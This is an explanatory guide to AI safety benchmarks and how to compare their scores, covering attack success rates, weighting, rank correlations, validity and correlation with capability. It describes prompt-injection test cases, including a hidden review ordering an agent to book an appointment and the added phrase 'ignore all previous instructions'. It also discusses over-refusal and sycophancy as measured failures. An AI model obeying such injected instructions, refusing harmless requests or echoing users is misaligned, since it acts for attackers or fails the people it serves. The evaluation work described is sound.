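# Choosing, comparing and reporting AI safety benchmarks

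## What a safety benchmark score is, and why two benchmarks can order models differently

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, meant to measure how safely an AI model behaves. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write code. A model connected to software like an email client or a browser, so that it can carry out tasks, is called an agent. Developers run safety benchmarks on their models before release and include many of the scores in a model report (also known as a model card or system card), the document on testing that they publish with a model. Readers use the scores to say which model is safer.

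Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, counted 40 safety benchmarks for agents alone. Different benchmarks often put the same models in different orders, sometimes because one benchmark is defective, but often because they measure different behaviors. For example, a model can refuse nearly every harmful request from its user and still obey a stranger's instruction buried in an email. To tell which explanation applies, a reader has to know how each benchmark produces its score.

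### From items to a score

A score has four parts: the test inputs, or items; the model's responses; a judge, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether a response counts as safe; and an average. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote the calculation down for attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate:

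attack success rate = (1/N) × [c(f(x₁), y) + c(f(x₂), y) + … + c(f(x_N), y)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the N inputs, f(x₁) is the model's response to the first input, and y is the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes. The judge, c, returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is safer. Other benchmarks use the same arithmetic but report the share of safe responses, so a higher score is safer.

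Every part of the formula involves a choice that can change the result. One is the length at which testers cut off a model's responses. Mazeika and colleagues found that this could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, at least with the simple text-matching judges used in earlier work, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments). For most behaviours, their judge is a language model further trained for the task, and it counts a clear attempt as a success even if the resulting code would not run. This keeps a model's skill from affecting the score. If only working code counted, a less competent model would look safer than a more competent one that attempted harmful requests just as often.

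Most benchmarks give every item equal weight in the average, so a topic with three times as many items has three times the influence on the score.

### The benchmarks that recur

Eight benchmarks often appear in model comparisons, and they differ considerably in the inputs they give a model and in what they count as a failure.

- HarmBench holds 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to harassment. Testers can send them as plain requests or as jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse.
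- *SORRY-Bench*, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), has 440 harmful requests, ten on each of 44 topics. A response that opens with an apology and then supplies the help still counts as compliance.
- *OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), covers over-refusal: refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get an answer. There are 80,000 such prompts, about 1,000 of them in a harder subset, plus 600 toxic prompts that a model should reject.
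- *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), consists of 817 questions that invite a popular falsehood, for instance about what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false.
- *AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), gives agents 110 harmful tasks (440 with variants), such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport. The agent works with imitation tools, and a hand-written checklist gives partial credit for each step that it completes.
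- *InjecAgent*, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), contains 1,054 cases of prompt injection: instructions hidden in material an agent reads, meant to make it act for an attacker. In one case the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review orders the agent to book an appointment.
- *AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is also about prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces, banks and travel agencies, and 629 cases that pair a task with an attack. A program inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether the attacker got what he wanted.
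- *R-Judge* (2024) is the odd one out, because the model under test does nothing risky itself. It reads records of what other agents did, 569 of them by the count of Li and colleagues, and has to recognise the unsafe ones.

### A score as a weighted average

Many benchmarks mix several test families, a test family being a group of tests that give a model the same kind of input and score the same behaviour. The overall score is then a weighted average. If the first family makes up a share w₁ of the items and the model is safe on a share s₁ of them, and so on for the others, then

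overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k, with the weights adding up to 1.

The values of s describe the model. The weights describe the benchmark, and they can decide which model comes out ahead.

Suppose that model A responds safely to 95% of direct harmful requests and 60% of injections, and model B to 85% and 90%. If a share w of a benchmark's items are direct requests and the rest are injections, A scores 95w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 35w percent and B scores 85w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 5w percent. A scores higher only if w is greater than 0.75. On a benchmark with 90% direct requests, A leads by 91.5 to 85.5. On a benchmark with 50% direct requests, B leads by 87.5 to 77.5, even though neither model's behavior has changed.

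When two models each lead in one of two families, the sizes of their leads determine the weights at which their total scores are equal. B leads by 30 points on injections and A leads by 10 on direct requests, so they tie when direct requests make up 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, of the total weight. If one model leads in every family, no choice of weights can reverse the order, so it makes sense to look at the family scores before the total.

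InjecAgent supplies a real case. Its attacks either harm the user directly, for example by unlocking the front door, or steal the user's data. In the basic version of the test, Zhan and colleagues measured these attack success rates for two models that have long since been superseded:

| Model | Direct harm | Data stealing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 8.7% | 37.1% | 23.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.4% | 20.1% | 16.7% |

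Qwen-72B was safer against direct harm, Mistral-7B against data theft, and Mistral-7B overall. By the shortcut, Qwen-72B would have come out ahead only if direct harm had made up more than about 78% of the cases. It made up 48%, because the benchmark happens to contain 30 attacker instructions of that type and 32 of the other. (The weights are not even quite the same for both models, since these rates leave out responses that the scoring program could not interpret.)

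The weights a benchmark gives to different topics affect its score even if nobody chose them. Xie and colleagues sorted the items of ten earlier datasets into 44 topics and found less than a third as many items on self-harm as on fraud. It is unlikely that anyone thought fraud was three times as important. Their remedy was to use ten items per topic. These equal weights are easier to defend, but a company that runs a counselling service would want different ones.

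### Why two benchmarks disagree

Two benchmarks may order the same models differently because they test different behaviours, because they test the same behaviour with different inputs, or because of noise. These explanations have different consequences, so it helps to find out which one applies before concluding that a benchmark is bad.

In OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between rejecting toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. Ranking the models by how often they refuse harmful requests and by how often they answer harmless ones would therefore produce nearly opposite orders, and both rankings would be correct. In a more extreme case, a model that replies "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by TruthfulQA's definition, as Lin and colleagues point out, but would have the worst possible over-refusal score.

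Refusing harmful requests and resisting injections are also different behaviours, even though both involve turning down an instruction. AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses a harmful request from the user, while AgentDojo tests whether an agent doing an ordinary task for the user ignores commands from someone else. Li and colleagues argue that the two behaviours draw on different capabilities, which would explain why a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

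The scoring rule also helps define the behaviour a benchmark measures. Under HarmBench's rule, an agent that tries to commit fraud and bungles it fails the safety test, while under AgentHarm's checklist it gets a lower harm score than an agent that succeeds. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model resists attacks or that it is not capable enough to carry them out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weak models often fell for an injection but then failed to carry it out.

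Two benchmarks that test the same behaviour can order models differently because their inputs differ. Zhan and colleagues ran their 1,054 cases a second time with one sentence added to each injection, telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions. The added sentence reversed the order of two models: OpenOrca-Mistral's attack success rate rose from 3.4% to 10.5%, while Claude-2's fell from 11.4% to 3.4%. The attacks' goals and the scoring rule were the same in both runs, and each rate was based on more than 500 usable responses, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The crude wording may have made the attack more conspicuous to Claude-2, but the rates alone can't establish that.

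A benchmark's input distribution is the mix of inputs from which its items are drawn, and a score is primarily evidence about how a model behaves on that mix. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, for example, use very different inputs. An InjecAgent case starts when the agent receives the text containing the attack, so the agent only has to react to it. In AgentDojo, the agent must first work out which tools to use, and it must complete the user's task as well. Results also vary within AgentDojo, where attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the simulated Slack workspace, while one attack in the travel agency never succeeded. Refusal rates shifted noticeably when Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 harmful requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, technical terms and translation.

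Sampling error can also make two benchmarks order models differently. A benchmark's items are a sample of the inputs that its makers could have written. If a model is safe on a share p of n independent items, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is safe on 90% of items, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 440 items and 4.2 points with 50. Li and colleagues ran 50 AgentHarm tasks per model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 and Minimax M2.7 scored 0.12, where lower is safer, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, running from 0.01 to 0.13 and from 0.06 to 0.24. A different set of 50 tasks could plausibly reverse their order. Scores also vary because models can answer the same item differently on different runs.

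Which of these explanations counts against a benchmark depends on what its publisher claims about it. Suppose the claim for SORRY-Bench is only that it measures how readily models refuse harmful requests. If another set of harmful requests orders the models differently, that counts against the claim, because it suggests that the ranking depends on one selection of topics and phrasings. A ranking that changes when somebody repeats the test with new items of the same kind also counts against it. A different order on AgentDojo does not, because AgentDojo's users make no harmful requests. The AgentDojo result would count against a broader claim that one model is safer than another, with no behaviour named.

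### Measuring how far two orders agree

A rank correlation is a number from −1 to +1 for how far two benchmarks order the same models alike. At +1 the orders are identical, at −1 one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that knowing one order says little about the other. The two common versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. To see how they work, add two models, C and D, to the earlier example and rank all four on each test family:

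| Model | Safe on direct requests | Rank | Safe on injections | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 60% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 85% | 2 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 3 | 75% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 4 | 50% | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's rho uses the distance that each model moves between the two lists. With n models and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

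The squared differences add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/60, or 0.40. Because of the squaring, one model that drops from first to last lowers rho more than several models that swap places with a neighbour.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models form six pairs. The two lists agree on which model is ahead in four of them (A and D, B and C, B and D, C and D) and disagree on two (A and B, A and C). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The share of pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, here two thirds. When several models tie, analysts usually use a variant, tau-b, that corrects for ties. Ties are common in safety testing. For example, ten of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested on InjecAgent scored 0.00.

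Neither number means much with so few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and nine of those rankings would have a rho of 0.40 or more with any given ranking.

For more than two benchmarks there is Kendall's W, which runs from 0, for no common order at all, to 1, for complete agreement. Add up each model's ranks across the benchmarks, take the squared deviation of each total from the average total, and sum these. With m benchmarks, n models and no ties,

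W = 12 × (sum of squared deviations) / (m²(n³ − n)).

In the example, the rank totals are 4, 3, 5 and 8, and their average is 5. The squared deviations sum to 14, so W is 168/240, or 0.70. This is the same agreement as a rho of 0.40 on a different scale, since with two benchmarks W always equals (rho + 1)/2. For random orders, W averages 1/m rather than 0, which is 0.50 for two benchmarks and 0.25 for four.

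All of these statistics require scores that run in the same direction, so that a higher score means safer on every benchmark or less safe on every benchmark. Ranking one benchmark by attack success rate and another by share of safe responses, both from high to low, reverses the sign of rho and tau. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for four agent-safety benchmarks, but their AgentDojo scores may be reversed, because they computed attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's security value, and AgentDojo's security check tests whether the attacker's goal was met.

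## Stating the claim and checking that a benchmark supports it

Scores can only support a claim if somebody has said what the claim is. Before looking at any benchmark, it helps to write down four things:

- the decision, for example which of two models a company will use to answer customer email;
- the behaviour that matters for the decision, for example ignoring instructions that strangers put in their messages;
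- the deployment setting, including the agent's tools, its users, the safeguards around it and the people who might attack it;
- the claim that the scores would have to support, worded so that a result could contradict it.

The claim also needs a unit, such as total harm or harm per conversation. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on mental-health conversations with American teenagers and estimated the potential harm from their responses. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the paper's standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated monthly burden of harm was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol, but so many more of these conversations were attributed to it (an estimated 20 times as many) that its burden per conversation was lower, at 0.34 compared with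 0.52 for claude-sonnet-5. The paper presents these numbers only as illustrations. A health ministry might care about total harm, while a parent choosing an app would want to know the harm per conversation.

With the claim on paper, the next task is to list everything that has to be true for a score to support it.

### Validity as an argument

Designers of school and psychological tests have worked on this problem for decades. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) describes validation as evaluating an argument. Anyone relying on a score states each inference from the test responses to the final claim, along with its assumptions, then checks whether the chain is complete and the assumptions are plausible. Validity here means how well the evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. For example, a SORRY-Bench score is better evidence about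 refusals than about how a model handles a stranger's email.

Kane also separates interpretations from uses. Evidence that a benchmark measures refusal accurately does not by itself justify using it to pick a model, and bad consequences can rule out a use even when the interpretation is correct. A medical helpline that chose the model with the highest refusal rate might leave callers without answers they need, even if the rate was accurate.

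A rival view holds that validity is a property of the test itself. For example, a test might be valid because the trait it is meant to measure causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, consider the two views compatible, since one concerns what validity is and the other how to establish it. Kane's view is more useful for choosing benchmarks, because the same benchmark can suit one decision and not another.

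Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's approach into a procedure for machine-learning benchmarks. The researcher defines the inference, specifies the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The researcher then repeats the procedure with the narrower inference.

The simplest inference is generalization, which uses a model's score on the benchmark's items to estimate its expected score on new items of the same kind. This is justified if the items are independent of the model (so the developer did not train on them), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. Conclusions about other kinds of input, or about a broad concept like safety, require further assumptions.

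### Is model A the safer email agent?

Suppose that a company wants an agent to read and answer its customers' email, and is choosing between models A and B from the earlier example. On a benchmark of 440 direct harmful requests, A responds safely to 95% and B to 85%. An employee concludes that model A is safer than model B as an email agent, so the company should use A. There are six inferences between the responses and that recommendation:

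| Inference | What must hold |
|---|---|
| From responses to scores | The judge recognises unsafe responses equally well for both models |
| From these items to others like them | Neither developer trained on the items, and there are enough of them to rule out chance |
| From the benchmark's inputs to the company's email | The model that does better on the benchmark's inputs also does better on the inputs the agent will receive |
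| From one behaviour to "safer" | No other behaviour that matters in the job reverses the order |
| From the model to the deployed agent | The company's tools, prompts and safeguards leave the order unchanged |
| From "safer" to the choice of a model | The difference is large enough to matter, given the costs and the agent's other work |

Scoring can go wrong in ways that don't show in the final number. On R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, always answering "unsafe" beat five of the models examined in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). Here, though, we assume that the company's judge is accurate. With 440 items, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a 10-point lead is five standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

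The scores on direct requests were accurate, but the conclusion was wrong for the company's email. The obvious danger there is an instruction hidden in a customer's message, and A handled only 60% of injections safely, compared with 90% for B.

The company could switch to an injection benchmark and claim that B is safer. This is a better argument, but it still has weaknesses. Most benchmark attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording a message until it works on the model in use. In the InjecAgent results, adding a single sentence reversed the order of two models. (The gap between testing and real use is even wider for benchmarks that only ask a model questions, an objection stated in the title of *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026).) B might also be less safe when there is no attacker, for instance by sending one customer's invoice to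 another. If an employee approves every outgoing message, most successful injections may do no damage with either model.

How much the difference matters depends on how often the agent receives each kind of input. Suppose it reads a million emails a year, one in 10,000 of them contains an injection, and employees make 20 harmful requests a year. Model A would obey 40 of the 100 injections and comply with 1 harmful request. Model B would obey 10 injections and comply with 3 harmful requests. The company should expect 41 failures a year from A and 13 from B. These frequencies are invented, but some estimate of them is needed to convert the scores into a number of incidents.

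For refusal benchmarks, Yu and colleagues propose a similar calculation that multiplies a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real queries. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05% of queries in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and sexual content made up 5.9%. The estimated failure frequencies are about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content, so a sevenfold difference in failure rates becomes a roughly 800-fold difference in failure frequency. (The paper gives 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) The method assumes that a model fails as often on real queries as on benchmark items, which is usually the inference that most needs checking.

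The email company might end up claiming only that, when an email contains an injection of the kinds tested and the agent has these tools and no human approval, B carries out the attacker's instruction less often than A. This is narrower than "B is safer", but the company can test it directly. If the true rates of safe behaviour are close to 60% and 90%, 50 attacked emails in its own system would probably be enough, since the standard error of the 30-point difference would be about 8 points.

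### Comparing a benchmark with other tests

Comparing a benchmark's results with those of other tests can also provide evidence of what it measures. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two requirements for psychological tests. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent evidence). Measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant evidence), so a test can fail by agreeing too closely with a test of something else.

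Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it. Scores on two questionnaires about different traits may correlate simply because people have habits in how they answer questionnaires. To separate trait from method, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. The correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait should be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits, even when those traits are measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be similar across methods.

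Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure was a test of social intelligence. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared it with a test of mental alertness. Both tests had parts based on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social-intelligence parts correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, but with the corresponding mental-alertness parts at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. Social comprehension thus correlated more strongly with ordinary comprehension than with the other parts of social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

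Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they compared how the rest ranked the models. Capability benchmarks for the same concept agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many correlations were near or below zero.

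In a regression, sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching of free text, or a language-model judge) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When the formats were grouped into just language-model judges and everything else, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement. Agreement between two refusal benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence for either one when both use language-model judges than when their scoring methods differ.

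Low agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several dimensions, and their groups were fairly broad. OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark, agreed much more closely with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, which is some evidence that it measures a distinct behaviour. The study covered only single-turn tests, in which a model receives one prompt and gives one response, so the email company could not rely on its findings to judge an injection benchmark.

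### How much evidence benchmark makers supply

The paper that introduces a benchmark should contain evidence on most of these conditions, but two large reviews suggest that much of it will be missing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those beyond the review's scope, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts checked these, kept 445, and coded how each benchmark defined its concept, chose its tasks, scored responses and justified its claims. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, recording which risks each covered, how it quantified them and how it connected scores to real-world harm.

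Problems begin with the definition of what a benchmark measures. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 78% of papers gave one, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 38% of the safety benchmarks in the other review explicitly grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or societal standard.

The choice of items is often a weak point too. Results generalize most straightforwardly when the items are a random sample, but only 17% of the 445 benchmarks used random sampling even in part. Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 81% tested only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, and just 34% came with a statement of which risks they left out. A reader who wants to know whether a benchmark covers misdirected invoices will usually have to read the items.

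Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 68% of the safety benchmarks relied on isolated, single-turn exchanges. An email agent reads, searches and sends messages over many steps, so a single-turn test misses most of its work.

Scores often lack the information needed for a decision. For 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. A benchmark without severity levels may count an insult and working malware as equal failures. In Bean and colleagues' review, 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that they measured what they claimed to.

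These counts are approximate. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues' sample omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 8% of it concerns alignment, the category closest to safety. Yu and colleagues likewise advise readers to treat their exact counts as indicative. A benchmark published without a justification may still be sound, but whoever uses its scores has to check.

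Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for that purpose, based on eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (test items that leak into training data), compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Error analysis is often the quickest of these for outsiders to do. If a model fails because it formats answers badly or misreads questions, its score partly measures formatting or comprehension.

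### Checking a safety score against general capability

For a safety benchmark, the most likely "something else" that it measures is general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a check for this. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. To put the benchmarks on one scale, they subtracted each benchmark's mean and divided by its standard deviation. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the results along which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component, and its value for a model is that model's capability score:

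capability score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardised result on the first benchmark and v₁ is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, each would be 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This score captured 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of results, so it summarises them fairly well.

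Finally, Ren and colleagues computed Spearman's rho between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with all safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
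| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Social bias | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the paper treated values below 0.40 as low. By its count, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

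These values describe long-outdated models, and some of the values are imprecise. With 26 models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA, but from −0.12 to 0.61 for CrowS-Pairs. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat models from the same family as independent.

A strongly negative correlation also calls for care. On WMDP, a model scores higher the fewer questions about dangerous science it can answer, so a correlation of −0.88 means that the benchmark is close to a capability test with the scoring reversed. Ren and colleagues reasonably conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since greater capability makes a model look worse on it. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, however, WMDP scores are hardly distinct from capability. For this reason, Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation when they test individual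 benchmarks.

Their larger study supports some of the earlier findings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group, though the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, and the test items suggest a reason. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with recent commercial models.

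Desai and colleagues obtained similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. The link looks weaker for agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a composite of knowledge tests correlated with how well agents completed tasks, but not consistently with their safety.

### What a correlation with capability can show

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the findings on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called shash42 objected that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may also have given newer models more safety training. A correlation could then reflect the history of AI development and be weak evidence of what the benchmark measures.

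An invented example shows how misleading the correlation could be. Take six models from three generations, with more safety training in each generation:

| Model | Generation | Capability rank (1 = lowest) | Safe responses | Safety rank (1 = lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 62% | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 58% | 1 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 77% | 4 |
| S | 2 | 4 | 73% | 3 |
| T | 3 | 5 | 92% | 6 |
| U | 3 | 6 | 88% | 5 |

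Each model's ranks on the two lists differ by one, so the squared differences sum to 6 and rho is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83, about as high as for TruthfulQA. But within every generation, the more capable model is less safe. Safety training produced the whole upward trend, and a developer who made a model more capable without adding safety training might well see its safety score fall.

Speaking for himself, adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and show nothing intrinsic about a benchmark. They can change, and they depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used. The post notes that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with capability among weaker models. He defended the correlations as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense within one class of models, or even one family.

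The strongest reading of the original paper is that a high correlation indicates that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". This reply supports only a weaker reading, which is still useful. A high correlation means that greater capability could explain a gain in the safety score, so anyone who credits the gain to safety work should rule that out.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by coin tosses would have a correlation near zero. A publisher could also lower the correlation by choosing which models to include, for example by adding weak models with heavy safety training. The correlation also doesn't measure how much a score rises with capability. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that if all models score nearly the same, nobody can advertise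 much of a gain, even if the correlation is high. It therefore makes sense to publish the list of models and the spread of their scores alongside the correlation.

Holding one of the two factors fixed gives better evidence. A developer can test the same model before and after safety training and check that its capability results have stayed about the same. An outsider can compare models within one family or generation, although there are usually only a few.

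Sometimes the scoring rule itself reveals the role of capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Some researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. If a model always states confidence c and is right in a share q of cases, then

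Brier score = (q − c)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that assigns 70% confidence to its answers and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. One that assigns 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident but gets a better (lower) score of 0.098. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier results and accuracy across chat models, against 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone. The formula explains this gap, so the conclusion that Brier scores reward accuracy does not depend on which models were tested.

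Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that researchers design benchmarks where that correlation is low. The second recommendation is mainly about where to direct research. If a problem shrinks anyway as models improve, safety researchers may do more good working on other problems. If a developer claims that a new training method made its model more truthful, a high correlation between TruthfulQA and capability is a serious problem for the claim. The cause of the difference matters much less if the email company is choosing between two finished models and claims only that B obeys fewer injections than A. That claim holds even if B ignores more attacks because it reads more carefully.

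## Testing whether benchmarks put the same models in the same order

A company choosing an email agent may find AgentHarm scores for all of its candidates but no prompt-injection results. The AgentHarm scores can replace a prompt-injection benchmark only if the two benchmarks rank models in much the same order. To find out, someone has to run both on the same models and compare the rankings.

### The procedure

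1. Choose a panel of models, and fix their versions and settings.
2. Run every model on every benchmark, after deciding what to do with crashed runs and unreadable answers.
3. Turn all the scores the same way, so that higher always means safer.
4. Check that each benchmark can tell the models apart.
5. Calculate a rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks, with a 95% interval.
6. Repeat the calculation on random subsets of the panel, and without each developer's models in turn.

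If some models lack a score on one benchmark, the correlations cover slightly different groups of models. The main result should therefore use only the models that have scores on every benchmark.

The third step is easy to get wrong, but you can check it quickly by scoring an agent that does nothing. Such an agent can't carry out an attack, so if the software gives it an attack success rate of 100%, the scale is reversed.

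The fourth step matters because a benchmark on which most models tie will have a low or unstable correlation with everything, whatever it measures. The same happens if the models' scores differ by less than the sampling error. One way to measure the problem is to split the items at random into two halves, score the models on each, and correlate the results. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full benchmark is about 2h/(1 + h). This is the correlation to expect between its scores and the scores from a fresh set of similar items. The reliabilities of two benchmarks, r₁ and r₂, limit how closely they can agree:

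expected correlation = correlation without noise × √(r₁ × r₂)

Two tests of exactly the same behaviour, with reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, would correlate at only about 0.72. If a researcher measured 0.65 between them, noise could explain nearly all of the disagreement. With reliabilities of 0.95, the same 0.65 would suggest that the tests really do measure different things. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.)

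For the fifth step, a rough interval comes from a standard transformation. Convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), go 1.96/√(n − 3) in each direction, where n is the number of models, and convert the two ends back. The intervals are wide for panels of the usual size:

| Models | 95% interval around 0 | 95% interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| 12 | −0.57 to 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
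| 18 | −0.47 to 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.88 |
| 40 | −0.31 to 0.31 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

Once the scores are reliable, adding test items doesn't narrow these intervals much. Only adding models does, and new models from the same developer help less than the formula implies because they tend to share training data and safety methods. This is why the sixth step leaves out one developer at a time.

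### How the choice of models changes the result

Capability benchmarks are a natural point of comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch's write-up has these last two numbers the other way round, but the rest of the text fits this order.)

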